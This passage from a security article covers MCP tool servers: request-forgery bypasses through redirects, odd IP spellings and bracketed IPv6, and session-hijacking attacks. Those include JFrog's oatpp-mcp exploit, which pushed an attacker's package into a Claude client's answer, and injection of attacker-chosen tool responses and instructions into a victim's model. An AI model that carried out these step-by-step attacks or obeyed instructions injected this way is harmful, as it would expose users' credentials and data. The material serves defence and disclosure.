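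The order of those operations matters. Another Codeep feature checked redirects only after it had requested every address in the chain. That check could keep the final response from reaching the model, but it couldn't undo what an internal service had done on receiving a request.

Less obvious downloads need the same treatment. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-41297 (GCVE-0-2026-41297)* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's plugin marketplace, where the code that downloaded plugin archives followed redirects to any destination. Developers may overlook such code if they associate request forgery only with the tool that reads web pages.

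Syed recommends that servers not follow redirects by default. A tool can instead return the new address to the model, which must then make a new call that goes through every check. If a server does follow redirects, it should remove login credentials when a redirect leads to a different site, because otherwise it could send the user's token to an attacker. According to Socket's *fetch mcp*, one fetching server removes them in this case.

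Library features for handling redirects safely can have flaws too. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-144579* (2026), published on 4 December, describes a way around the "safe" redirect mode of curl_cffi, a Python library for web requests. The flaw is rated 9.2 for severity and affects versions 0.15.0 to 0.17.0. A maintained library is still usually the better choice, because one update fixes every program that uses it.

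### Why hand-written checks miss addresses

An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number. People normally write it as four decimal numbers separated by dots, but many programs also accept a single number, or parts in octal or hexadecimal. Codeep's release notes give the example of 2130706433, which is 127.0.0.1 written as one decimal number. A check that blocks text starting with "127." lets this form through, and the networking software then converts it and connects to loopback.

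IPv6 adds more ways to write the same address because some of its formats contain an IPv4 address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) describes how one such format bypassed the private-address check in auth-fetch-mcp 3.0.1, a fetching server. The standard URL parser rewrote the loopback address `[::ffff:127.0.0.1]` as `[::ffff:7f00:1]`, the same address in hexadecimal. The server's check recognised only the dotted form, so it let the request through. Version 3.0.2 fixes the flaw.

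Codeep made the same mistake and now classifies addresses by their bytes, which are the same however the address is written. The program also has to extract any IPv4 address embedded in an IPv6 address and check it against the IPv4 ranges. The web-security organisation OWASP (2024) warns of a related problem when software converts unusual Unicode characters into ordinary ones. If the conversion happens after the check, the program contacts a different name from the one it checked.

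For these reasons, Model Context Protocol advises developers not to write their own IP validation. auth-fetch-mcp shows that a standard parser for step 1 isn't enough. Step 4 also needs a library that treats an address as a number.

### A server that failed twice

The fetching server mcp-fetch-server has had two flaws of this kind in a year, and it tried to block private addresses both times.

The *CVE Vulnerability Report* explains the earlier flaw, CVE-2025-65513. The server called a function that expected a hostname or IP address, such as `192.168.1.1`, but passed it the whole URL, including `http://` and the path. A whole URL never matches a private address, so the function always returned "false" and the server blocked nothing. The server should have parsed the URL and passed only the hostname. A single test with a private address would have revealed the mistake.

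Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package* (2025) lists versions before 1.1.0 as vulnerable. Version 1.1.0 turned out to have the second flaw, CVE-2026-141591, which version 1.2.0 fixes.

OffSeq places the new flaw in two functions, `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`. The second name suggests that version 1.1.0 looked up hostnames and checked the resulting addresses. The flaw could be a missing address range, an unrecognised spelling of an address, or a gap between the check and the connection.

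VulnCheck, the security company that scored the flaw's severity, rated the attack as low in complexity and free of special conditions. An address that the functions misjudged fits that rating better than DNS rebinding does, because rebinding requires the attacker to change a DNS answer at the right moment. But analysts apply these ratings unevenly, so the rating is too weak a clue to identify the missing step.

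The 9.2 rating also applies to the worst case, in which anyone on the internet can send the server a URL. If the server runs over stdio, an attacker first has to get the model to pass the URL to it.

A different server with a similar name, mcp-fetch, is a better-documented example of a careful check that failed. According to Glama's *RELEASE NOTES v1.5.1* (2025), in September 2025 the server accepted only HTTP and HTTPS, blocked internal address ranges, checked DNS answers, and validated up to three redirects itself. Eleven months later, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347* (2026) reported a way to bypass these protections.

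The cause was a pair of square brackets. URLs put brackets around an IPv6 address to separate it from the port number. VulnCheck's advisory on mcp-fetch traces what followed:

1. The server took the hostname from the parsed URL with its brackets still attached.
2. The function that recognises IP addresses didn't accept the brackets, so the server skipped its range check and treated the text as a name.
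3. The DNS look-up found no addresses for that name.
4. The server found no private address in an empty list and reported the destination as safe.
5. The HTTP library removed the brackets and connected.

The developer could have stopped this by removing the brackets in step 1 or by refusing an empty answer in step 4, since a program shouldn't send a request when it can't determine the destination. The second fix is more valuable because it also covers mistakes that nobody has found yet.

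A list of features is therefore weak evidence that a server is safe. *Safe Fetch MCP Server* describes a design that covers every step, including a check of the final address, so its spelling doesn't matter, but the release notes for mcp-fetch were also thorough. Testing helps only if it includes the difficult cases. Syed's scanner, mcp-safeguard, sends a tool one harmless address, one that redirects to a restricted destination, and the metadata address itself. None uses an unusual spelling or DNS rebinding, so a server like mcp-fetch could pass.

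### Allowlists and blocklists

OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) tells developers to use an allowlist, which lists the only schemes, ports and destinations a program may use. It rejects blocklists, which list the destinations a program must refuse, because "attackers have payload lists, tools, and skills to bypass deny lists". Cornucopia's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* reproduces this advice.

A documentation tool can follow this advice, since its developer knows which sites hold the documentation. A general browsing tool can't, because its user may ask for any page on the internet. It has to accept all public addresses and refuse the rest. This is still a form of blocklist, but if the program tests the resolved address, it is much harder to bypass than a filter on the text of the URL.

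An allowlist also stops the model from using the tool to send private data to an attacker's website, even if a prompt injection has caused the model to collect that data. A block on private addresses doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's website is public.

Allowlists can fail in several ways:

- The program may compare names too loosely. If it only looks for `docs.example.com` somewhere in the hostname, it also accepts `docs.example.com.attacker.example`.
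- A permitted site may let anyone publish pages, as many code-hosting and file-storage services do. An attacker can then put instructions there or collect data.
- A permitted site may redirect elsewhere, as in Google's MCP Toolbox flaw, so the program still needs the other steps.
- One tool may have no list, as Stanciuc reported of JPMorgan's documentation server. A developer can avoid this by sending every tool's requests through one shared function.

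Some tools have to reach private addresses, for example to search a company's internal wiki. The operator should then permit only that host and port and refuse all other internal requests. Safe Fetch has a setting that opens private ranges for local development, but according to its description, the setting never opens the metadata address. This exception is sensible because a tool that reads web pages has no reason to fetch the machine's credentials.

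### Egress proxies

A check inside a program covers only the requests that pass through it. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to call curl directly, and Codeep found that its own check on such commands was easy to bypass. A server that controls a browser has a similar problem, because a page can load images, scripts and frames from addresses that the model never requested.

An egress proxy applies one policy to all of this traffic. Model Context Protocol suggests Smokescreen, an open-source proxy from the payments company Stripe, for clients that run on servers. The client sends Smokescreen the name of the machine to connect to. Smokescreen looks up the name, refuses internal addresses and makes the connection itself, so an attacker can't change the address between the check and the connection. Each redirect produces a new request, which the proxy also checks.

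A proxy that forwards requests without checking addresses can reopen the gap that step 5 closes. The program may look up a name and approve the resulting address, but the proxy then looks up the name again and connects to whatever address it receives. The address check therefore has to be in the proxy.

The operator also needs a firewall rule that blocks direct connections, because some programs ignore proxy settings. Even then, several kinds of request remain possible:

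- Requests to public machines still get through unless the proxy has an allowlist, so an agent can still send stolen data out.
- Requests to loopback usually never reach the proxy, because a program can connect to its own machine directly.
- With HTTPS, the proxy normally sees only the hostname and port, so it can't permit one page on a site and refuse another.

### Container network rules

An operator can run a tool server in a container, which is an isolated environment for programs. With default settings, a container can still usually contact the internet and often the local network, so the operator has to add rules that limit which addresses it can reach. Syed recommends enforcing such limits in the operating system or container, independently of any checks in the tool server.

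These rules apply to the destination address of each packet. At that point the address has only one form, so alternative spellings, redirects and DNS rebinding do not bypass the rules. An operator can deny the ranges in the table above and permit everything else. This would have stopped the forged requests to other internal machines in all the cases described here.

The rules don't normally cover loopback inside the container. In Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, several containers can share one loopback address, so a forged request could still reach a program in a neighbouring container. The rules must also permit DNS look-ups, which an attacker can use to send out small amounts of data. Because the rules filter by IP address rather than by name, they are poorly suited to permitting only certain websites, which often share or change addresses.

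Kubernetes also accepts network rules even when the installed networking software can't enforce them, in which case they have no effect. Operators should test the rules from inside the container by sending a request they should block.

### Metadata services that require a token

Operators can also limit what an attacker gains when a forged request gets through. On Amazon's cloud, the most useful change is to require IMDSv2, the newer metadata service.

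A program gets the token that IMDSv2 requires by sending a PUT request that specifies how long the token should last, up to six hours. A tool that accepts only a URL can't send this request, so IMDSv2 rejects requests forged through it. IMDSv2 also doesn't issue a token if the PUT request has an `X-Forwarded-For` header, which many proxies add.

Amazon lets a machine accept requests to both versions of its instance metadata service at once, so a forged GET request still works unless the operator makes tokens mandatory. Even then, an attacker can obtain credentials through a tool that lets the caller choose the method and headers, as a general tool for calling web services might. An attacker who can run code on the machine can also request a token like any other program.

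For containers, the limit on network hops also matters. By default, the packet that carries the token can make only one hop, which often keeps it from reaching a program inside a container. Operators sometimes raise the limit to two so that their containers can get credentials, but this gives a tool server in a container the same access.

Google's and Microsoft's services require only a fixed header, not a token, so if a tool lets callers add headers, a caller can meet this requirement with a single GET request.

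These measures protect only the metadata service and don't limit what stolen credentials can do. The operator should give the machine's role only the permissions that the tool server needs, and a server that only fetches public web pages needs none.

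## How session hijacking works

In session hijacking, an attacker connects to a networked server and poses as one of its users by presenting a session ID that the server gave to that user's client. Checks on outgoing requests do not prevent this. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, but servers that use earlier revisions can still have them. The stdio transport needs no session ID, because each server process has only one client.

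### What servers kept under a session ID

HTTP treats every request as separate, so a server with many clients needs a way to recognize requests from a client that has already connected. Networked MCP servers typically gave each client an ID when it first connected and looked it up whenever a message arrived.

In HTTP+SSE, the server put the session ID in the address where the client posted its messages, such as `/message/abc123`. The server sent its responses through the event stream the client had opened at the start.

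The original Model Context Protocol text for this transport required the server to supply an address but didn't mention session IDs, so it had no rules for generating them.

In Go (2025), an early implementation by the developers of the Go programming language, the server stored a queue of up to 100 incoming messages for each session ID, along with the open connection on which it wrote its responses. When a message arrived, the server looked up the ID in the URL and, if the session existed, added the message to its queue. The server didn't check who had sent the message.

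Streamable HTTP moved the session ID into a header. According to the Model Context Protocol transports page, a server could return an `Mcp-Session-Id` header with its answer to the client's first message, and the client then had to include that header in every later request. After the server ended a session, it answered requests containing that ID with status code 404, and the client had to start a new session. A client could also end a session with a DELETE request.

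Streams sometimes break, so a server could number its events and keep them for a while. A reconnecting client sent a `Last-Event-ID` header with the number of the last event it had received, and the server could resend any later events.

A server could use one session ID to keep track of a client's open streams, undelivered messages, available tools and any data that the server's tools saved between calls. An attacker who gets the ID may be able to read or change all of this.

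### Impersonation

In impersonation, the attacker calls tools as the victim. The Model Context Protocol security guidance for the November 2025 revision describes four steps:

1. The user's client logs in, and the server creates a session.
2. The attacker obtains the session ID.
3. The attacker sends a tool call with that ID.
4. The server finds the session, makes no further check and runs the tool with the user's permissions.

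The server's mistake is in step 4. A session ID shows only that the sender knows the ID. If the server treats it as proof of identity, the ID works like a password, but developers and operators rarely protect it like one. Ramu (2026), a talk at an OWASP conference, compares session IDs to bearer tokens, credentials that work for whoever holds them.

Some servers check the user's credentials only during the first exchange. Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* describes a test for this. The tester sends a request with a valid session ID but without the `Authorization` header, which normally carries the user's access token. If the server responds as usual, it's relying on the ID alone.

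A server can pass this test and still be vulnerable, because it may check that a token is valid without checking whose it is. The official Python development kit (SDK) had this flaw, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026). A customer of a shared service could log in with their own account, add another customer's session ID and send messages in that customer's session. A tester can find it only by sending one user's session ID with another user's token.

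In the Python SDK, the transport determined what the attacker gained. With Streamable HTTP, the server returned the result in its response to the attacker's request, so the attacker could run a tool and read the result. With HTTP+SSE, the server sent the result to the victim's event stream, so the victim's client received a response to a request it hadn't made. The attacker couldn't see that response, but could still delete a file or send a message if the server had a tool for it.

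### Injection

In the other attack, the attacker uses that stray response to get text to the victim's model. With HTTP+SSE, any successful request in the victim's session can produce such a response, but with Streamable HTTP, the attacker needs another way to get the message onto the victim's stream.

One way is through a shared queue. Large services often run several copies of a server behind one address, and a client's requests may reach any of them. The copies can use a shared queue to pass each message to the copy that holds the client's stream. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes the attack with two copies, A and B:

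1. The victim's client connects to server A and receives a session ID.
2. The attacker sends server B a request with the same ID.
3. Server B puts the resulting event in the shared queue under that ID.
4. Server A checks the queue for events with the victim's ID and finds the attacker's.
5. Server A sends the event to the victim's client.
6. The client acts on it, typically by passing its text to the model.

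The client can't easily detect this, because the message comes from the right server over the right connection. Server B could have stopped the attack before step 3 by checking whether the sender owned the session.

The server produces the message in response to a request, so the attacker often can't write it directly, but they can choose the tool and its arguments. If the server has a tool that fetches web pages, for example, the attacker can make it fetch their own page, which contains instructions for the victim's model. This turns the attack into a prompt injection through a page the victim never requested.

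The guidance also describes an attack through a resumed stream. The attacker sends a request in the victim's session and breaks the connection before the response arrives. The server keeps the response and may deliver it when the victim's client next reconnects. The transport rules should make this difficult, because they allow a server to resend only messages from the stream that broke, and the victim's client resumes its own stream, not the attacker's. The attack therefore seems to work only if the server breaks this rule, for example by storing undelivered messages by session rather than by stream.

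In another variant, the attacker changes which tools the victim's model can use. Some servers have a tool that enables other tools. If the attacker calls it in the victim's session, the server notifies the victim's client that the tool list has changed. The client fetches the new list, and the model may gain access to tools that the user doesn't know are enabled.

### The oatpp-mcp case

The best-documented case of injection is CVE-2025-6515, a flaw in oatpp-mcp. This library adds MCP to Oat++, an open-source C++ web framework. The software company JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) explains how its researchers exploited the flaw.

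The library supports HTTP+SSE. It stored each session as an object in the server's memory and used the object's memory address, written as a number, as the session ID. Two sessions that exist at the same time can't have the same address, but an ID can repeat later. When a session ends, the program frees its memory, and common memory allocators often give the same address to a later object.

An attacker could exploit this as follows:

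1. The attacker opens many sessions in quick succession, records their IDs and closes them.
2. A victim connects. The server places the new session at one of the freed addresses, so the victim gets an ID that the attacker has already recorded.
3. The attacker sends requests with the recorded IDs.
4. When one of these IDs matches the victim's, the server processes the request and sends the response to the victim's stream.

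The victim's client still has to accept the response. Most clients accept a response only if its number matches a request they have sent, but many assign these numbers by counting up from a low starting point. The attacker can therefore send many requests with low numbers until one matches a request the client is waiting on.

JFrog demonstrated the attack with a Claude client and a test server that returned Python package names. The user asked for a package for image processing while the attacker sent the server many requests for a different package, using old session IDs. Claude showed the user the attacker's package, and the client dropped the response to the user's own request. A developer who installed such a package could run the attacker's code.

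JFrog built the test server for this purpose, so the demonstration shows that the attack works but not that any server in use was equally easy to exploit. The attack also has several preconditions:

- The application uses oatpp-mcp with HTTP+SSE. The library also supports stdio, which this flaw doesn't affect.
- The attacker can reach the server over the network.
- A victim connects after the attacker has collected IDs and receives one of them.
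- The client accepts the attacker's response before the genuine one arrives.

JFrog rated the flaw's severity 6.8 out of 10. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6515* (2025), the score reflects a complex attack that depends on something the victim does but doesn't require the attacker to have an account. It also reflects a high impact on data integrity and none on confidentiality, which makes sense because the responses go to the victim.

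JFrog's advisory *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) offered no mitigation when it appeared on 20 October. Judging by the attack's preconditions, operators can mitigate it by switching to stdio or limiting who can reach the port.

MCP's transport pages recommend unique, cryptographically secure session IDs but don't require them, and the recommendation covers only Streamable HTTP, not the older HTTP+SSE transport that oatpp-mcp used. JFrog overstates these pages when it writes that the library violated an MCP requirement for such IDs, though the November 2025 security guidance does make secure, unpredictable IDs mandatory. A developer who followed the original HTTP+SSE text exactly could have made the same mistake.

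### How long it takes to guess an ID

If a server generates its IDs at random, an attacker can't collect them in advance and has to guess. With *b* random bits there are 2^*b* possible IDs. If *N* sessions are live, each guess has a probability of *N*/2^*b* of matching one of them, so an attacker needs about 2^*b*/*N* guesses on average. At *r* guesses per second, this gives:

expected time = 2^*b* / (*N* × *r*)

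Suppose a busy server has 10,000 live sessions and the attacker makes 1,000 guesses per second. The attacker then covers the equivalent of 10 million IDs per second:

| Random bits | Possible IDs | Expected time to the first match |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 × 10^9 | About 7 minutes |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | About 58,000 years |
| 122 (a random UUID) | 5.3 × 10^36 | About 10^22 years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^24 years |

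The Python SDK used random UUIDs as session IDs. A random UUID is a standard 128-bit identifier with six fixed bits, so an attacker would have had to guess the other 122, which was never realistic.

The formula in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses gives half these times, or just under four minutes for 32 bits. It's correct for a single live session, because an attacker who never repeats a guess finds the ID after trying half the possible IDs on average. With thousands of live sessions, the first match comes after about 2^*b*/*N* guesses, so the formula above is more accurate. The difference equals one random bit, which doesn't matter in practice at 128 bits.

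Recommendations differ on how many bits a session ID needs. OWASP's archived page *Insufficient Session-ID Length* recommends IDs at least 128 bits long. A later version, *Insufficient Session ID Length*, recommends at least 64 bits of entropy, which means 64 bits that the attacker can't predict. JFrog recommends at least 128 bits of entropy.

For the server in the table, 64 bits would be enough. But if an attacker made a million guesses per second against a service with a million live sessions, the expected time to guess a valid session ID would fall to about seven months at 64 bits, compared with about 10^19 years at 128 bits. Using 128 bits makes sense because the extra bits add almost no load to the server.

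A long ID can still have little entropy. MITRE points out that IDs have almost none if a server issues them in ascending order. The memory addresses that oatpp-mcp used as session IDs had the same problem. The library converted each address to a 64-bit number, but an attacker with a list of recently freed addresses needed to try only those. The times in the table don't apply to such IDs.

### How random IDs leak

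A session ID's randomness only protects against guessing, so it doesn't help once an attacker has the ID. According to OSV, an attacker could obtain a Python SDK session ID from logs or by observing the network.

HTTP+SSE makes leaks through logs more likely because it usually puts the session ID in the URL. Web servers and proxies commonly record the URL of every request, so each message can leave another copy of the ID in a log file. Support staff may have access to these files, which companies often send to an outside service for analysis. Anyone who finds the ID there can use it until the session ends.

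Streamable HTTP sends the session ID in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header, which most access logs don't record by default. The ID can still leak if a developer logs all headers while debugging or pastes a failed request into a support ticket. Without HTTPS, anyone who can observe the traffic can read the ID, whether it is in the URL or a header.

### Session flaws in the official libraries

In 2026, researchers reported session flaws in several of the SDKs that MCP's maintainers publish. These matter more than a flaw in a single server because many developers rely on an SDK to handle sessions.

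| SDK | Advisory | Severity | Fixed in | What another client could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | CVE-2026-25536 | 7.1 | 1.26.0 | Receive a response meant for someone else |
| Ruby | CVE-2026-33946 | 8.2 | 0.9.2 | Take over the victim's event stream |
| Python | PYSEC-2026-3482 | 7.1 | 1.27.2 | Send messages in the victim's session |
| Ruby | CVE-2026-67431 | 8.3 | 0.23.0 | Call tools in the victim's session |

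The Ruby scores use a newer version of the rating system, so they aren't directly comparable with the other two.

The first Ruby flaw let an attacker intercept responses. GCVE's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026) explains that the SDK stored only one event stream per session. If a second client connected with the same session ID, the SDK replaced the victim's stream with the new client's. The attacker then received the tool responses and notifications, and the victim received nothing. OSV's *CVE-2026-33946* (2026) dates the disclosure to 27 March and lists version 0.9.2 as the fix.

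The second Ruby flaw worked in the other direction. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-67431* (2026), published on 29 July, the SDK still didn't tie a session to its owner, so someone with a stolen session ID could call tools in the victim's session. The March fix therefore can't have added an ownership check. According to Mondoo's *GHSA-5p9g-j988-pcwv*, the server runs the attacker's call and sends the response to the victim, who takes it for a legitimate one.

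The demonstrations of both flaws used the SDK's example server and started from a known session ID. They show what an attacker can do with an ID, but not how often attackers obtain one.

GCVE's advisory also compares the ten official SDKs. In March, only the C# and Go SDKs tied sessions to users. Most of the others checked only that a session existed. The advisory cites the Python SDK as a good example because it rejected a second event stream for the same session. That protected the victim's existing stream, but the SDK still accepted messages from other users until version 1.27.2.

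The Python SDK had a related flaw in an experimental feature for long-running tasks. NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-2298* reports that the feature gave each task an ID but did not record which session had created it. Any connected client could list other clients' tasks, read their results or cancel them. Random task IDs would not have helped, because clients could get the IDs from the server's task list. Version 1.27.2 fixes this flaw too.

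#### A leak without a stolen ID

The TypeScript flaw could expose one client's data to another without anyone stealing a session ID. Docker's *CVE-2026-25536* traces it to servers that used one server object for several clients. Each client numbered its requests from 0, and the server used those numbers to match responses to connections.

Suppose Alice's client and Bob's client each send a request with ID 0 at about the same time. The server records that request 0 belongs to Alice's connection, then overwrites that record when Bob's request arrives. When Alice's result is ready, the server sends it to Bob. Both users had permission to make their requests, so checking permissions on each request would not have prevented the leak.

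OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and says the problem was most common in stateless servers, which don't keep sessions. A developer can avoid the problem by creating a separate server object for each client.

### Tying a session to its user

Several defences limit what an attacker can do with a session ID, but each leaves something open:

| Defence | What it stops | What remains possible |
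|---|---|---|
| Random IDs with 128 bits of entropy | Guessing and collecting IDs in advance | Use of a leaked ID |
| Authorization of every request | Use of an ID by someone without a credential | Use of an ID by another logged-in user |
| Keys of the form `user_id:session_id` | Impersonation and injection by other users | Attacks with the victim's own access token |
| One event stream per session | Takeover of a stream that is already open | Tool calls with a stolen ID |
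| Expiry | Use of old IDs | Use of an ID soon after it leaks |

The Model Context Protocol guidance makes two of these rules mandatory. Servers that implement authorization must verify every incoming request, and no server may use a session for authentication. A server may therefore use the session ID to find stored data, but it must establish the user's identity from a credential on each request.

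The guidance also recommends storing session data under a key that combines the user's ID with the session ID. Suppose the victim is user 42 and has session `abc`. The attacker is user 7 and has learned the session ID:

1. The attacker sends a request with session ID `abc` and their own access token.
2. The server verifies the token and reads from it that the sender is user 7.
3. The server looks for data under `7:abc` and finds none, because the victim's data is under `42:abc`.

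The attacker can't claim to be user 42, because the server takes the user ID from the verified token, not from a field the client fills in. Combining the user ID and session ID into one key also protects a shared queue. Server B stores the attacker's event under `7:abc`, while server A looks only for events under `42:abc`.

Alternatively, Auth0 suggests making the session ID a signed token that names the user. The server compares that name with the user in the access token and refuses the request if they differ. The attacker can't change the name without invalidating the signature.

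Either method works only if the server can tell its users apart. The fixed Python SDK records which OAuth client created a session, along with the user's identity if the developer's token-checking code supplies it. An OAuth client is an application, so if many people use the same hosted application and the code doesn't supply their identities, the server treats them as one user, and one of them can still use another's session. OSV therefore tells developers of such services to make sure each person's identity reaches the SDK.

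When the identities differ, the fixed SDK returns the same 404 response as for a session that doesn't exist, so an attacker can't tell from the response whether a session ID is valid.

A server without a login has no user to tie a session to. Anyone who can reach it can open a session and call its tools, so the session ID protects only the data and messages in other people's sessions. That protection works only if the IDs are hard to guess and don't leak.

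Expiry shortens the time in which someone can use an ID from an old log. It also lowers *N* in the guessing formula. Radical Notion's *CWE-6*, which reproduces MITRE's text, argues for a short timeout because people who leave without logging out add to the number of valid sessions. The Ruby SDK didn't expire sessions by default before version 0.23.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-67430* (2026) treats this as a separate flaw because an attacker could open sessions until the server ran out of memory.

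A session ID has to be random as well as short-lived. Expiry would not have fixed oatpp-mcp, because its IDs became useful to an attacker when old sessions ended and freed their memory addresses for reuse.

Client developers can also make injection harder. JFrog advises them to use unpredictable message identifiers instead of a simple counter, and to reject any message that doesn't match an expected identifier and type. Trying low numbers would then no longer work for an attacker. Random identifiers would also have prevented the TypeScript leak, because two clients would almost never choose the same one.

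## What changed when MCP removed sessions

The revision of 28 July 2026 removed session IDs from the Model Context Protocol, so a server that supports only that revision has no session IDs for an attacker to steal. Many servers still need to keep state between calls, and they now issue their own identifiers. A server that doesn't check who sent such an identifier can still let one user act on another's data.

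### One tool call, before and after

Under the November 2025 revision, a client that wanted to look up a train first sent an `initialize` request with its protocol version and capabilities. It then confirmed that it was ready, and only after that could it call the tool. As Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, points out, this handshake was mandatory but the session ID was not. If the server issued one, the tool call looked like this:

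```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25
Mcp-Session-Id: 5b0c7e12-...

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_trains",
            "arguments": {"from": "Leeds", "to": "York"}}}
```

Since July 2026, the client can send the tool call straight away:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: find_trains
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

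{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_trains",
            "arguments": {"from": "Leeds", "to": "York"},
            "_meta": {
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
                {"name": "travel-app", "version": "2.1"},
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"}}}
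```

The `_meta` field now carries what the handshake used to establish. If the server requires a login, both versions also need an access token. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the other replacements:

| Until the November 2025 revision | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Handshake before the first call | Version and capabilities in every request, with an optional `server/discover` call |
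| `Mcp-Session-Id` header | No equivalent; servers can pass identifiers as tool arguments |
| GET request that opens a stream for server messages | `subscriptions/listen`, a POST request whose response stays open |
| `Last-Event-ID` header to resume a broken stream | The client sends the request again with a new ID |
| Separate requests from the server to the client | The server returns its questions as a result, and the client repeats the call with the answers |

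Repeating a request after a broken connection can make the tool run twice. The server should treat the disconnection as a cancellation, but the tool may already have finished. A payment tool therefore needs a way to recognise a repeated request, or it may charge the user again.

### Why the maintainers removed sessions

The maintainers removed sessions mainly to make large services easier to run. These services use a load balancer to distribute requests among copies of a server. With sessions, it had to keep sending each client to the same copy, or all the copies had to share a store of session data. Now any copy can answer any request.

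*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal to remove sessions, also argues that they were a poor place to keep data because clients never agreed on how long a session should last. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one for as long as they were running. A shopping basket tied to a session would therefore be lost between calls in ChatGPT and shared by every conversation in most desktop applications.

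Sessions also made it unsafe to reuse a server's list of tools, because the list could differ between sessions. If an agent started 20 sub-agents that each used 10 servers, they might have to fetch 200 lists. Without sessions, the agent can fetch 10 lists and share them.

Few developers used session IDs for anything. Alexander reports a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, in which a language model classified the code. In 90% of the servers, the developer's own code never referred to a session ID. In 3.7%, it used one for stored data, routing or login, and in the rest it only set one up.

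Security was not among the main reasons for removing sessions. Alexander discusses it as a consequence of the change and argues that the new identifiers appear in more places than session IDs did but don't create a new class of vulnerability.

### What happens to each session attack

If a server accepts only the new revision, most of the attacks on sessions no longer work:

| Attack | Removed? | Why |
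|---|---|---|
| Guessing session IDs or collecting them in advance | Yes | The server issues none |
| Calling tools with a leaked session ID | Yes | The server ignores the header |
| Sending a tool response to the victim through a shared queue | Yes | The response goes to whoever sent the request |
| Injecting a message through a resumed stream | Yes | Streams can't be resumed |
| Taking over a victim's event stream | Yes | Each request has its own stream |
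| Enabling extra tools in a victim's session | Yes | A tool call may no longer change the tool list |
| Mixing up two clients' responses, as in the TypeScript SDK | No | Two clients can still use the same request number |

The TypeScript flaw remains possible because it came from sharing one server object among several clients, not from session IDs. The new rules require a client's request number to be unique only among that client's unanswered requests.

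A server that runs as several copies still needs a shared queue for change notifications because, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for PHP, the copy that publishes a change often isn't the one holding the client's stream. Each notification carries the number of the `subscriptions/listen` request that opened the stream. Many clients count up from a low number, so two clients can easily use the same one. A server that routed notifications by this number alone could send them to the wrong client. This risk is inferred from the message format, not from a reported flaw.

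### Identifiers that tools return

A server that needs to keep state between calls can now create an identifier, called a handle, and return it in a tool result. The model then includes the handle in later calls. The protocol treats a handle as ordinary text, so the server has to control who may use it.

Suppose an online shop keeps each basket under a handle and doesn't record who owns it:

1. Alice's agent calls `create_basket`, and the server returns a `basket_id`.
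2. Alice pastes the conversation into a support forum, where Bob finds the handle.
3. Bob logs in to the shop with his own account and calls `view_basket` with Alice's handle.
4. The server confirms that Bob's access token is valid, finds the basket and returns its contents.

Bob could also change the order or, if the shop has saved Alice's payment details, check out at her expense. Servers made the same mistake with session IDs, and the defence is the same. If the server stores the basket under a key of the form `user_id:handle`, Bob's request won't retrieve it. Descope, which sells login software, notes that the revision kept this advice almost word for word.

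The combined key also prevents deliberate sharing, one of the advantages of handles that Alexander lists. A shop that lets a family share a basket needs a list of permitted users for each basket, as Google Docs has for each document.

On a server without a login, anyone who has the handle can use it. Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime for such handles, and a reference design from the Agentic AI Foundation also uses 128 bits. The sample handle in Alexander's proposal, `bsk_a1b2c3`, is far too short for real use. Its six lower-case letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations. If 10,000 baskets were live, an attacker making 1,000 guesses per second would find one in less than four minutes on average.

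Handles are easier to leak than session IDs because the model reads them. They can end up in chat logs and in instructions to sub-agents, and an attacker can use prompt injection to try to extract one. If the server checks that the caller owns the handle, other users can't use a leaked one. This check doesn't help if the injection makes Alice's own agent change her basket, because that call carries Alice's token.

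Backslash Security describes the old session IDs as bound to a user and validated centrally, and the newer handles as having no built-in binding. This comparison makes the old design look safer than it was, because most of the official SDKs still didn't tie sessions to users in March 2026.

### Data that passes through the client

Some tools need an answer from the user, such as permission to delete files, before they can finish. The server now ends the call with a result marked `input_required`, which contains the question. It can add a string called `requestState` that records how far the work has got. The client asks the user, then repeats the original call with the answer and the same string. Any copy of the server can continue from there.

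Because the client holds the string, a malicious client can change it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a server that records step 1, three file names and the operation "delete" in the string. The client changes the step to 2 and substitutes a different file. The server then treats the deletion as already confirmed by the user and deletes that file.

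Encoding the string doesn't prevent this. The Model Context Protocol maintainers' announcement of the release candidate included a sample `requestState` in Base64, which anyone can decode and rewrite. The sample contains a step number and three file names, with no protection against changes. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), by contrast, labels its example as protected by authenticated encryption.

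That page requires servers to treat the string as if an attacker controlled it. If the string affects permissions, access to data or what the application does, the server must protect it against changes. One method is an HMAC, a code that the server calculates from the string with a secret key. A client that changes the string can't calculate a matching code.

An attacker could still copy another user's string without changing it, so servers should include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the protected data, and check all three. These checks don't stop a user from sending the same string twice. If a voucher may be redeemed only once, the server has to keep a record of used vouchers.

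### Long-running tasks

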